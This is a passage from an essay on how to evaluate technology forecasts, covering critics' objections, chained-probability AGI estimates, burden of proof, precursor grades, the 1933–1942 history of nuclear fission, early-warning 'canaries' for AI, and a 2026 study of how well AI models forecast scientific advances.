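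The critic's own wording matters because, as Armstrong and colleagues observe, rival experts often make broad arguments that don't address each other. Their audience then has to choose by taste or by which expert it admires more. Forecasters can also pick critics who are easy to answer, so a reader should look for objections in the critics' own writing.

In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans discusses two common replies that only look like answers: that a new device doesn't work, and that people always say that about new devices. Neither helps to predict anything, because people laughed both at inventions that later succeeded and at ones that never did. Evans wants a theory of why the device will get better, or why it won't. He compares the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which could fly about 200 metres, with the Bell Rocket Belt, which could keep a person in the air for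 21 seconds. The belt burned almost a litre of fuel a second, so half an hour in the air would have taken nearly two tonnes, more than anyone could carry on their back. Nothing comparable limited the aeroplane, and six years after the Wrights' flight Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel. Evans says people knew about the belt's problem in 1962, so that part of his argument doesn't rely on hindsight. His claim that the aeroplane had an obvious path to improvement is harder to accept without hindsight.

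### When an objection defeats only one design

Even an objection that nobody can answer may rule out less than the critic thinks. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke argued this in "Hazards of Prophecy", two chapters of his book *Profiles of the Future*. He divided mistaken pessimism into failures of nerve and failures of imagination. In a failure of nerve, critics have the facts but refuse to believe what follows from them. For example, the astronomer Simon Newcomb "proved" that flight was impossible when the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print.

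A failure of imagination occurs when nobody has yet discovered the decisive fact. The main example in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), an abridged reprint of the chapter on imagination, is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn the chemical composition of the heavenly bodies. Within fifty years of his death, astronomers were doing so with the spectroscope. Clarke did not blame Comte, because nobody could have imagined the instrument. Clarke drew on cases like this, and on Ernest Rutherford's mockery of atomic power a few years before the first chain reaction, to conclude that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible "is very probably wrong". But he collected striking mistakes and did not count how often such scientists were right.

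The essayist Gwern explains the logic behind Clarke's examples in *Technology Forecasting*. A technology fails only if every way of building it fails, so a critic has to rule out all of them to show that it won't arrive. Critics typically treat a technology as a chain in which every part has to work, and declare the whole thing impossible when they find a part that won't. But engineers can replace that part or redesign the system to work without it. A critic could have said correctly that the Wright brothers' methods would never reproduce the flight of a bird, but people could fly without reproducing it. If graphics chips are too slow to fill a virtual-reality headset with fine detail, engineers can draw the fine detail only where the eye is looking.

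The argument that a technology can be built in many ways supports a forecast that it will eventually arrive much better than it supports a forecast of a particular design or date. In the nineteenth century Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer. According to Clarke, he could not finish it because nobody could yet make its gears precisely enough. A dozen years after Babbage's death, his biographer wrote that the machine would doubtless remain a theoretical possibility forever. He was wrong about automatic computing, which arrived with electronics in the 1940s. But an investor who had backed Babbage's machine because there are many ways to build a computer would have lost the money.

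The argument can also excuse any forecast. Clarke held that breakthroughs can never be anticipated and that no picture of the future is valid without them. If so, they support every forecast equally, and a reader can't use them to choose between two. Fisher and Severini describe an extreme version from 1983, when the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge was more certain that technology would transform humanity than of how it would happen. He wrote that the process could not yet be predicted and was "not important". Evans discusses a similar case in aviation, where Hiram Maxim wrote that in the late nineteenth century he had solved every problem of flight except the engine, because steam engines were too heavy for their power. Evans points out that waiting for an unknown invention at an unknown date is not a plan, even though the internal combustion engine later solved Maxim's remaining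 problem.

Gwern's examples are themselves biased towards successful projects. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each pursued several methods in parallel, and in each at least one worked. Both had almost unlimited money, and both are famous because they succeeded. His essay doesn't include projects that tried several methods and failed with all of them.

Gwern accepts two kinds of objection that defeat a whole goal. One is a law of nature that applies to every design. His example is cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope that someone will revive them. Proof that the brain loses all the relevant information within hours of death would refute it. A chain of guesses, such as a 10% chance of dying in a hospital and a 10% chance that the company survives, doesn't refute it, because people can die elsewhere and another company can take over the bodies.

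The other is a bottleneck, a difficult step that every version of the technology has to pass through. Gwern compares two ways of producing a human genome with chosen traits. In iterated embryo selection, scientists would repeatedly turn stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and he thinks there is probably only one workable way to do this. In genome synthesis, they would assemble the DNA from scratch, and many methods for doing so compete. Embryo selection had a considerable head start, but he bet on synthesis because the failure of one method would not stop synthesis as a whole. A reader can ask of any objection whether it applies to one route or to all of them.

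### Forecasts that need many steps

If every route has to pass through the same steps, the critics' calculation is the better one. The best-known recent example is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, who was an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote it for a contest on the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, held by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The contest defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically valuable work at roughly human cost. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean that such systems must already be in use on a large scale by then. They listed ten things that have to happen and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

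| Step, by 2043 | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Doing a person's work costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| The supply of chips and power grows enough | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
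| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| A depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

The final figure is much lower than their opinion of AI might suggest. They gave the algorithms a 60% chance, and expected AGI to become substantially more likely after 2043. They were most pessimistic about cost. They estimated that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain and would improve by a factor of no more than about 100 in fifteen years. A cheap AGI would therefore probably have to need far less computation than a brain does. The conclusion doesn't depend on that step alone, because setting its probability to 100% raises the final figure only to 2.5%.

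The chance that *A* and *B* both happen is the chance of *A* multiplied by the chance of *B* given *A*, whether or not they are independent, and the same rule extends to ten steps. The frequent objection that the steps in arguments of this kind aren't independent is therefore mistaken as stated. However, people who estimate the later steps may forget to imagine a world in which the earlier ones have succeeded.

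Treating related steps as independent can cause a large error. If AI is equally likely to be an easy problem, with a 90% chance of success at each of ten steps, or a hard one, with a 30% chance at each, then each step considered separately has a 60% chance. But each success makes it more likely that the problem is easy, so the chance rises to 75% at the second step, 84% at the third and 88% at the fourth. The chance of completing all ten is 17%, whereas using 60% for every step would give 0.6%.

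Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss the danger of overlooking parallel routes, and admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low number. In their defence, they say they worded the steps broadly enough to cover many designs, and assumed that a world on course for AGI would build chip factories and power stations far faster than today's. They also assumed it would face a greater risk of war and regulation, which lowers the product. This is a good answer because it states the objections fairly and the estimates show what they did in response. It may still be incomplete. For example, one machine could learn a skill at human speed and pass it on to a million copies, which might make faster learning unnecessary for some jobs.

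The table below compares the two kinds of reasoning, with invented numbers.

| What the forecast needs | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| All of ten steps, each 0.8 given the ones before | 0.8¹⁰ | 11% |
| All of ten steps, each 0.6 given the ones before | 0.6¹⁰ | 0.6% |
| All of ten steps in the easy-or-hard example | ½ × 0.9¹⁰ + ½ × 0.3¹⁰ | 17% |
| Any of three independent routes, each 0.1 | 1 − 0.9³ | 27% |
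| Any of three routes, each 0.1, that share a doubtful part | 0.2 × (1 − 0.5³) | 17.5% |

In the last row, all three routes need a part that has a 20% chance of existing, and each route has a 50% chance of working if the part exists. Each route still has a 10% chance on its own, but having three helps less because they all fail without the part. Shared causes therefore usually raise the chance that a chain of steps succeeds and lower the chance that at least one of several alternative routes does.

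A forecaster can also lower the product just by dividing the steps more finely. If a step with a 60% chance is split into two equal halves, each half should get about 77%, because 0.77 × 0.77 is roughly 0.6. Giving each half 60% cuts the chance of completing the step to 36% without any new evidence. A reader can test for this by merging neighbouring steps and checking whether the combined figure still looks reasonable.

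Seventeen years remain before the 2043 deadline, so nobody can yet say whether the forecast was right. Expert opinion has moved against it on one definition. Between the last two AI Impacts surveys, the researchers' date for machines that can do every task moved from just after the deadline to just before it, while their date for every occupation stayed decades beyond it. These opinions about the outcome don't test any of the ten steps. Even the outcome may settle little, because if AGI hasn't arrived by 2043, the roughly 10% chance given by the most doubtful of the contest's judges will look about as reasonable as 0.4%.

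### Dartmouth and Dreyfus

Two early forecasts about AI show how hard it can be to apply the test before the outcome is known. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer research project at Dartmouth College, and their proposal gave artificial intelligence its name. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. They thought ten people could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these in two months.

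Armstrong and colleagues think an impartial reader at the time would have trusted the Dartmouth proposal. The four researchers who wrote it included the founder of information theory and the designer of IBM's first mass-produced computer, and they had a record of reducing hard problems to simple models that worked. They divided the problem into parts and discussed several difficulties, including the inefficiency of searching every possibility and the gap between everyday and formal language. They also stated the assumption their forecast depended on, that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

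The Dartmouth proposers had little evidence for that assumption, and they didn't lower their confidence to match. Armstrong and colleagues identify two objections that people could have raised in 1955. Philosophers had long pointed out how subtle the mind is, so the early successes of formal models might have covered only the easy cases. The IBM 701 had only 73,728 bits of memory, about nine kilobytes, so anyone who expected intelligence from such machines was assuming that most of the brain's processing was wasted. Neither objection proved that the project would fail, and Armstrong and colleagues think the proposers needed only to be humbler about which parts might turn out to be hard.

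They judge that the proposal's predictions were very wrong, and that none of the tasks was complete even in 2014. This is somewhat harsh, because the proposal promised only "a significant advance" on one or more of the problems. But that phrase is so vague that almost any result could fit it.

In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in *Alchemy and AI*, a paper for RAND. He had no particular expertise in computers and insulted the people who did. He argued that AI research followed a cycle of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade too, and that good chess programs were a long way off. His reasons were that human language is ambiguous, that people rely on context to understand it, and that they recognise objects by unconscious processes that the programs of the day lacked. Armstrong and colleagues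 find him right on most of this, and for the right reasons. They conclude that "by all reasonable measures" the Dartmouth predictions should have been much more reliable than his, but that the reverse was true.

Those measures mostly concern the forecasters' expertise, their experience and the quality of their plan. The objections test would have done somewhat better, because it doesn't require anyone to decide whom to trust. A researcher in 1965 could have ignored Dreyfus's manners and background and asked how a program would choose between two meanings of a sentence. If nobody had a good answer, the researcher should have expected slower progress. Dreyfus also fails the test on his larger claim. He wrote that nothing could then be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and that in the long run people would have to consider non-digital machines. His evidence was about existing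 programs, and he did not consider that researchers might find other methods. They did, and digital computers became better at chess than any human.

It is easy to divide Dreyfus's claims this neatly in hindsight. Armstrong and colleagues think that people in 1965 would have been justified in finding him implausible. But in *Forecasting transformative AI*, the foundation executive Holden Karnofsky quotes a later review of early AI forecasts whose author thinks he would have found Dreyfus persuasive at the time, though he isn't confident of it.

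When Armstrong posted the case online as *AI prediction case study 2*, one commenter objected that there was nothing to learn from Dreyfus, because he said "never" to everything and a forecaster who always gives the same answer will sometimes be right. The commenter wanted to judge forecasters on many predictions and compare them with a simple rule such as "nothing will happen". Armstrong replied that he didn't consider Dreyfus a good forecaster in general, but wanted to know how the experts of 1965 could have recognised that this particular paper was right. The commenter's method is better for deciding whose forecasts to trust, but it can't settle whether an objection is sound. A person who objects to everything can still find a real problem, which the forecaster has to answer.

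### Who has to make the case

The objections test assumes that forecasters owe their critics an answer. Critics make forecasts too, though, and both sides often say that the other has more to prove. In Fisher and Severini's account, the dispute over whether AI will transform society has less to do with technical facts than with people's views of history and technological change. They call the two sides transformationalists and sceptics, and identify three questions that divide them:

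- whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, and whether people could recognise one
- how long a period forecasters should study and predict
- whether innovation will accelerate, keep a steady pace or stagnate

Fisher and Severini believe that science can't prove an answer to any of these questions. They place the heavier burden of proof on transformationalists, who in their view have to show that such an intelligence is feasible and recognisable, that history works in much the same way over long periods, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. But they think sceptics' S-curves deserve as much scrutiny as exponentials. In the early 2000s, Theodore Modis, a prominent critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72% of people. It has reached about 92% in the United States, though Modis had said that his forecast was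 only notional.

These critics ask for more than many forecasts of transformation need. A machine could replace most workers without truly understanding anything. Armstrong and colleagues note that even John Searle, whose Chinese room argument denies that programs understand, said the argument puts no limit on what programs can do. Progress doesn't have to be exponential either, since steady progress would reach a fixed goal if it lasted long enough. Although no experiment can prove how innovation will develop, evidence can still make one answer more likely. Fisher and Severini themselves cite research by Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity halves about every 13 years. This data gives a reason to doubt that innovation will accelerate, without relying on a philosophy of history.

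Karnofsky (2021) argues against placing a heavy burden of proof on such forecasts. He suggests that when people find a forecast too wild to believe, they usually have in mind a reference class in which such things almost never happen. Different classes give very different starting points. The chance that any given century is the most important in history is tiny, and Karnofsky admits that he gives his own claim about a hundred times the probability this starting point allows, even after adjusting for how early in history people now live. The past two centuries of steady economic growth also make rapid change seem unlikely, and he says this makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 or earlier. The same forecast looks less strange against a much longer record, as with Hanson's growth modes.

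He gives more attention to a report that uses almost no information about AI except how long people have worked on it without success. The simplest version of this reasoning is Laplace's rule. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next *m* years is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

By 2021, researchers had been trying to build AGI for 65 years, counting from 1956, so the rule gives a 15/81, or 19%, chance of success in the following fifteen years. If they had been trying for two thousand years, it would give less than 1%. The report starts from more cautious assumptions and puts the chance of AGI at 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky's forecasts for a similar kind of AI were more than 10%, about 50% and about two-thirds for the same dates. He considers the report's figures "not much lower" than his.

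That is true for 2036, but less so for the later dates. The gap is easier to measure in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds have to rise almost sevenfold to get from 13% to 50%, and eightfold to get from 20% to two-thirds. Karnofsky therefore needs evidence that would be seven or eight times as likely if he were right as if he were wrong. That is a substantial requirement, but good evidence could meet it. The report's independence is also limited, because it came from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky discloses he helped to run.

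Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022) reproduces an email in which Karnofsky says that specific arguments for a date after 2100 are "reasonably close to nonexistent". A sceptic can keep to the report's starting estimate of 20% without such an argument, but needs one to go far below it. Going from the report's 8% by 2036 to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% by 2043 cuts the odds by a factor of more than twenty, even though the deadline is seven years later. Part of that drop comes from their stricter definition, which requires cheap systems at work throughout the economy, and their ten steps have to justify the rest.

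## Checking for scientific precursors

Laplace's rule and similar starting estimates depend on how long people have tried and failed, and don't account for any progress they made. Sixty-five years of failure that ended with a working prototype should give a forecaster more hope than sixty-five years that produced nothing. In the precursor test, a reader accounts for this progress by checking which parts of the promised technology already exist, and in what form.

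### Grades of precursor

The table ranks five kinds of precursor from weakest to strongest and shows technology readiness levels beside them. These levels form a nine-step scale that NASA, the US space agency, developed for its own projects and that many other agencies have adopted.

| What exists | Nearest readiness level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No known law forbids the technology | None | Reviving people frozen after death |
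| Nature already does it | 1 at most | Aeroplanes in 1800, because birds fly |
| Someone has shown the effect in a laboratory | 3 | The Twente fertility chip in 2010 |
| The components exist | 4 to 5 | Reusable rockets in about 1980 |
| A working prototype exists | 6 to 7 | Self-driving cars in about 1986 |

The match is approximate because NASA's scale is for equipment under development. Level 1 means that scientists have observed the basic principle. The table omits Level 2, a concept on paper, because anyone can write one down. Level 8 is a finished system that has passed its tests, and Level 9 is a system in regular use, so neither needs a forecast of whether it will work.

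Almost everything not yet invented meets the weakest grade. An example in nature is better evidence because it proves the effect is possible, but engineers may have to produce it another way. The sun holds its fusing gas together by gravity, for example, which no reactor on Earth can copy. A laboratory result shows that people can produce the effect themselves, if the result is real, unlike the one announced as cold fusion. If the battery company has made one cheap cell by hand, it has reached this grade but still doesn't know whether a factory can make millions at that price. Components that work separately may fail when combined, and a prototype may cost too much or break too often to sell.

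These grades describe what people have achieved. They don't give dates, and a project can stay at the same readiness level for decades.

### Brooks's rule and Szabo's

In *The Rodney Brooks Rules for Predicting a Technology's Commercial Success* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018), the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggests judging how far off a technology is by how far it has already been developed. He considers it a long way off if nobody has demonstrated it in a laboratory, even if physics allows it, and still distant if only prototypes exist. It may arrive fairly soon if people already use versions of it on a large scale and most of the remaining improvements are gradual. He argues that people find out whether a possible technology is practical only by trying it. Engineers who build on existing practice already know how to solve many of the problems they will meet, so they can estimate the rest, but nobody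 can say whether or when a completely new idea will succeed.

One of his examples is SpaceX's Falcon rocket, whose first stage flies back and lands upright so the company can reuse it. The stage steers on the way down with grid fins, small lattices that stick out from its side. Sergey Belotserkovskiy developed the theory of these fins in Russia in the 1950s, and engineers have used them since the 1970s on missiles, guided bombs and the escape system of the Soyuz capsule. Much of the rest is old too. The engines descend from the German V-2 of the 1940s, astronauts landed a rocket upright on the Moon in 1969, and an experimental rocket called the DC-X took off and landed upright half a dozen times in the 1990s.

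Brooks drew up this list when Falcon rockets were already landing. Somebody with the same list in the late 1990s would have had good reason to think reusable rockets were feasible, but no particular reason to expect SpaceX's first successful landing in 2015 rather than 2005. It can also take decades to turn a prototype into a product. A German team had a van drive itself on a public highway in about 1986, and 32 years later Brooks still placed Waymo's driverless taxis at the demonstration stage. He also thinks the Hyperloop, a plan to send passenger capsules through a nearly airless tube at almost the speed of sound, would be very hard to build. No single part looks too hard to him, but engineers would have to develop and combine many new ones.

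The computer scientist Nick Szabo recommends a quicker check, which is to look for an easier project that would deliver much of the same value and ask why nobody has carried it out. For example, some futurists propose permanent settlements on the ocean. Szabo asks why there aren't already communities living on cruise ships, and why oil companies haven't moved their workers' families out to the platforms. If hardly anyone wants the easy version, the expensive one probably won't attract many people either. For the battery company, an easier version might be a battery that sits beside a solar farm, where it can be heavy and bulky. If nobody can make even that for a tenth of today's price, the company should explain why its portable battery will reach that price.

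The check can mislead. One of Szabo's readers pointed out that a cruise ship with permanent residents does exist, so the question is how many people want to live that way. A missing easy version may mean only that nobody has tried, as another reader suggested with the joke about an economist who ignores a banknote on the pavement because, if it were real, somebody would already have picked it up. Szabo therefore also asks whether the forecaster has proposed a cheap experiment that could soon show the idea to be wrong.

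### Nuclear fission, 1933 to 1942

Nuclear energy is a hard case for all these rules. In *Nuclear Fission* (1986), Badash, Hodes and Tiddens reconstructed, year by year, what scientists and newspapers said about it, so a reader can apply the test to what people knew at the time.

By 1933 physicists had known for about three decades that atoms contain enormous amounts of energy. The year before, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons at Ernest Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in a hundred million caused a split. If every proton carried a million electron volts, the beam used about six million times as much energy as it released. In September 1933 Rutherford said that anyone who claimed people could use atomic energy with present means and present knowledge was "talking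 moonshine", and he was right about the means and knowledge of the time. A careful outsider could have known that the energy existed, that it kept the stars hot, and that the only known ways of releasing it were far too inefficient to be practical.

The remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany for London after Hitler came to power. He thought of a chain reaction while crossing a street, on 12 September 1933 according to the book chapter *Moonshine*. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If an element gave out two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would spread by itself. Szilard recalled that he didn't see how to find such an element, in a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep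 it secret.

Outsiders couldn't read the patent, but they could have come across the idea. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau said in 1934 that a reaction started by neutrons that released more neutrons would solve the problem. Frédéric Joliot-Curie spoke of explosive chain reactions at the Nobel ceremonies in 1935. In January 1936 Rutherford himself told an audience that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if someone could produce them in quantity using little energy. By then a careful outsider could have known what kind of reaction was needed, but not whether one existed.

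For the next three years the evidence seemed to get worse. Szilard had hoped to use beryllium because its last neutron seemed barely bound. Edward Teller told Web of Stories that this was a mistake, but physicists did not yet know atomic weights accurately enough to see it. Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more people learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote getting practical energy from them seemed. In the last days of 1938 Szilard gave up on another candidate, indium, and asked the Admiralty to withdraw his patent.

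Nuclear fission had already occurred in laboratories. From 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and appeared to be making new, heavier elements, but they were splitting the uranium. The known atomic weights implied that splitting a heavy nucleus would release energy. Badash and colleagues explain that physicists had only seen small pieces break off a nucleus and weren't prepared to believe that large ones could. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that uranium might be breaking into large pieces, but physicists ignored her. An outsider who followed the experts in late 1938 would have concluded that atomic energy was getting further away.

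That December, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the nucleus had split and released about 200 million electron volts. Bohr and Fermi announced the discovery at a conference in Washington on 26 January 1939, and it was on the front page of the city's *Evening Star* two days later, so any newspaper reader could know from then on that the effect was real.

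What remained unknown was how many neutrons came out. If each fission releases ν neutrons on average and a share *p* of them splits another nucleus, then each generation of fissions is

*k* = ν*p*

times as large as the one before, and the reaction sustains itself if *k* is at least 1. Teams in Paris and New York got values for ν of 2 and 3.5 in March and April. The correct value is about 2.5, so two neutrons in five have to split another nucleus, and the others can escape or disappear into impurities. The Paris team published its figure in *Nature* on 22 April. Within a week, officials in Germany and Britain were trying to secure supplies of uranium.

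Badash and colleagues conclude that by the end of 1939 any literate person could have known that atomic bombs were conceivable. It was much less clear how hard they would be to build. In April 1939 Bohr reasoned that separating enough uranium-235, the rare form of uranium, would take the efforts of an entire country. In spring 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb needed only a few kilograms of it, not tons, but by then the war had made such work secret. American physicists had also stopped publishing theirs by the middle of that year. When Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, outsiders knew little more than they had in 1940, except that physicists had stopped publishing.

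Fission therefore went from a recognised laboratory effect to a working reactor in less than four years, though under Brooks's rule it would have counted as distant throughout. Nuclear fusion, in which light nuclei join together, had reached the same grade earlier. Mark Oliphant, Paul Harteck and Rutherford produced it in the laboratory in 1934, but nobody yet runs a fusion power station. Money explains part of the difference, since the American bomb project cost two billion dollars. But the next step was also much easier for fission. Cold uranium in a stack of graphite can sustain a chain reaction, whereas a fusion reactor has to hold extremely hot gas inside magnetic fields that engineers still struggle to control. The grade alone doesn't show this difference, so it helps to ask what the next grade requires.

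### What the fission case is evidence for

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, uses this history in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* to argue that a technology often still seems decades away a few years before it arrives, even to the people building it. Besides Rutherford and Fermi, he cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off. Yudkowsky accepts that there were signs, but argues that people at the time could not tell which ones mattered, and that hindsight makes the right ones stand out. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the same three cases in *The Precipice* to argue for limited trust in experts' confident dismissals.

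Both rely on an exchange from early 1939, which *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, also recounts. Fermi responded "Nuts!" to the idea of a chain reaction. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said 10%. Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if people may die of it.

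A critic who agreed with much of Ord's and Yudkowsky's conclusion replied online that these cases support it less clearly than they suggest. Rutherford's dismissal provoked Szilard into having the idea, so its failure was less of a coincidence than it appears. Rutherford may also have played down the prospect on purpose. Some evidence for this is that in about 1930 he privately told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's defence. Fermi's 10% estimate may have been sound, since events that a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Finally, Ord and Yudkowsky probably knew of these cases because the experts had been wrong, and people who look for famous mistakes will find a few whether experts are usually right or usually wrong.

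Others replied that technology looks even less predictable if dismissing an invention can help bring it about. One commenter argued that Fermi's exact percentage is a distraction. Fermi was the world's leading expert on neutrons, yet four years before he ran the first reactor he thought a chain reaction was probably impossible, so he must have lacked most of the information that would have settled the question. The commenter also thought it hardly matters whether an expert is wrong or says "remote" and means 10%, because the listener gets the same false impression.

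Fermi's judgment looks somewhat better when the dates are considered. Badash and colleagues place his "Nuts!" at around 1 February 1939, less than a week after the Washington announcement and before anyone had counted the neutrons. By March, when he had evidence of neutrons, he had agreed to delay publishing his results. He changed his mind within weeks, as a forecaster should when the decisive measurement comes in. Yudkowsky also believes that Fermi later said useful fission power was fifty years away, but admits that he didn't keep the citation.

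If something hasn't happened in nature, that is only weak evidence that a machine can't do it, because a machine can arrange the materials differently. Fermi's defenders sometimes argue that if chain reactions were possible, the Earth would already have exploded, but ore in the ground isn't surrounded by purified graphite. *If Anyone Builds It* treats this argument as an excuse people have invented for him, but physicists of the time did reason this way. Rutherford told a friend that he slept soundly because anything of the kind would have happened long ago, and Frisch at first thought the existence of uranium deposits ruled out a chain reaction.

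One such case proves that leading experts can miss a breakthrough a few years ahead, but it can't show how often they do. Suppose that events to which Fermi gave a 10% chance really happened half the time. The chain reaction would then be five times as likely as if his percentages were accurate, and for a forecast chosen at random, that would be fairly strong evidence that they weren't. But people tell this story because the unlikely thing happened, and they would almost certainly have found some such story even if his percentages were accurate, so the case is much weaker evidence than a randomly chosen forecast would be.

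### Artificial canaries

Forecasters can name precursors beforehand instead of explaining them afterwards. Coal miners used to take canaries underground because bad air harmed the birds before it harmed people. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes three steps for finding similar early warnings for AI.

Researchers first ask experts which milestones lie on the way to an important event. The questions have to suit each expert's knowledge. Someone who builds machine-learning systems knows little about the route to human-level AI but a lot about where current methods fail, so researchers can ask about those failures and turn each one into a milestone. A group of experts then draws a map, with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would allow progress on the second. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows, or those that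 every route to a later milestone passes through.

As an illustration, the two researchers used interviews with 25 experts from computer science, neuroscience and other fields about what kept machine learning from performing like an average adult on economically important tasks. The resulting map had three candidate canaries:

- representations that separate the parts of a scene or sentence, so that a system can recombine them
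- flexible memory, which would let a system keep learning and revise what it had learned
- the ability to reason about things it cannot see, such as numbers or intentions

Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves, without the group of experts that their method requires, and they call the map far from definitive, but it still illustrates the difficulty. They made the first canary a precursor to grammar and mathematical reasoning. If an AI system became good at mathematics and nobody had found such representations inside it, either the arrow would be wrong or the system would have reached the milestone without anyone noticing. Each milestone therefore needs a test that shows when somebody has reached it. AI systems doing AI research, an obvious candidate for a canary of faster progress, would need such a test too.

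The researchers suggest a low threshold for what counts as a canary because they would rather monitor some false ones than miss a real one. That is reasonable for a regulator who can easily watch ten research areas, but less so for an investor who has to choose one. The method also assumes some time between the canary and the event, as in 1939, when governments had a few years. The researchers admit that a canary could lead to very rapid progress, that the map might help people build the thing it warns about, and that only trials can show how accurate the method is.

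### Can AI models pick out what comes next?

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models, rather than people, use existing science to forecast advances. The researchers turned 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026 into 17,429 questions of four types. They gave these to six models and scored each model on advances published after its training data ended.

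| Question | Best result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Will this advance happen by a given date? | 52.6% correct | 50% by chance |
| Which of four approaches will achieve it? | 79.2% correct | 25% by chance |
| What method would achieve it? | 5.04 out of 10 | No baseline |
| When will it appear? | Median error of 4 months | All six models were too late |

In one advance, researchers showed that a new kind of drug strengthens morphine's pain relief without further harming breathing or the heart. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrongly predicted that nobody would show this by December 2025. It also answered yes to an altered version of the claim, in which the drug did not strengthen the pain relief. It dated the breakthrough itself to November 2029, almost four years too late.

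The yes-or-no results are poor, but they may not measure forecasting. GPT-5.4 scored 49.1% on advances from after its cutoff and about 50.3% on earlier ones. It may be failing on the fine detail of the questions, since it couldn't tell real results from altered ones even when it could in principle have read about the real ones.

The models' late dates may partly reflect how the questions were chosen. Every date question was about an advance that had happened by March 2026, so the sample leaves out advances that looked equally close in 2024 but still haven't happened. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would therefore tend to give dates that were too late for this set. Wu and colleagues also report that giving every advance the average date of the whole set beat all the models, but nobody could have known that average beforehand. One of their questions about the future avoids the selection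 problem. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test in which AI agents operate a computer, was 79.6%, and the researchers asked the models when it would reach 83%. All of them gave a date later than May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4%. One question is weak evidence, but the models' dates were again too late.

On a sample of 500 advances, access to web pages from before the cutoff raised GPT-5.4's score for dates by only 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unrestricted search, which let it find the answers, added another 0.44. People given the same documents as GPT-4o, an older model, did better than it on 100 advances in AI, scoring 73% against 52.5% on the yes-or-no questions and 67% against 40% on the choice of approach. But the people took part after many of these advances had happened. The researchers told them to skip any they recognised, though they could still draw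 on other things they had learned since GPT-4o's training ended in 2023. All six models are also older than today's best, so the scores don't measure what the best current models can do.

### Many candidates, few successes

GPT-5.4 did well at recognising the approach that worked among three alternatives. When it had to propose an approach itself, its suggestions were often scientifically plausible but scored only 3.3 out of 10 for resemblance to the one that worked. People who look for precursors face the same difficulty. The few earlier results that led to a technology can be traced once it exists, but beforehand they are among many others that look just as promising.

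Histories of the bomb begin with uranium because it worked, but in the 1930s the possible precursors of atomic energy also included beryllium, indium and ever larger particle accelerators. In January 1933 the Berlin physicist Arno Brasch was optimistic about experiments on a Swiss mountain that used lightning to accelerate particles.

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 proposed technologies eventually succeed, and all 20 have an early laboratory demonstration. So do 180 of the 980 that fail. Someone who studies only the successes will find a precursor every time and may conclude that precursors predict success. But of the 200 proposals with a demonstration, only 10% succeed, compared with 2% of all proposals. The test is still useful because it eliminates the other 800.

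To find the real figures, someone has to count the demonstrations that led nowhere, and few books cover those. For a single forecast, the reader can ask the forecaster to name the missing piece in advance, as Rutherford did in 1936, and to say what result would count as finding it. The reader can then ask how many other results the forecaster would have accepted as a precursor. If almost any laboratory result would have counted, finding one adds very little to the forecast's credibility.

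## What the record of past forecasts says about the tests

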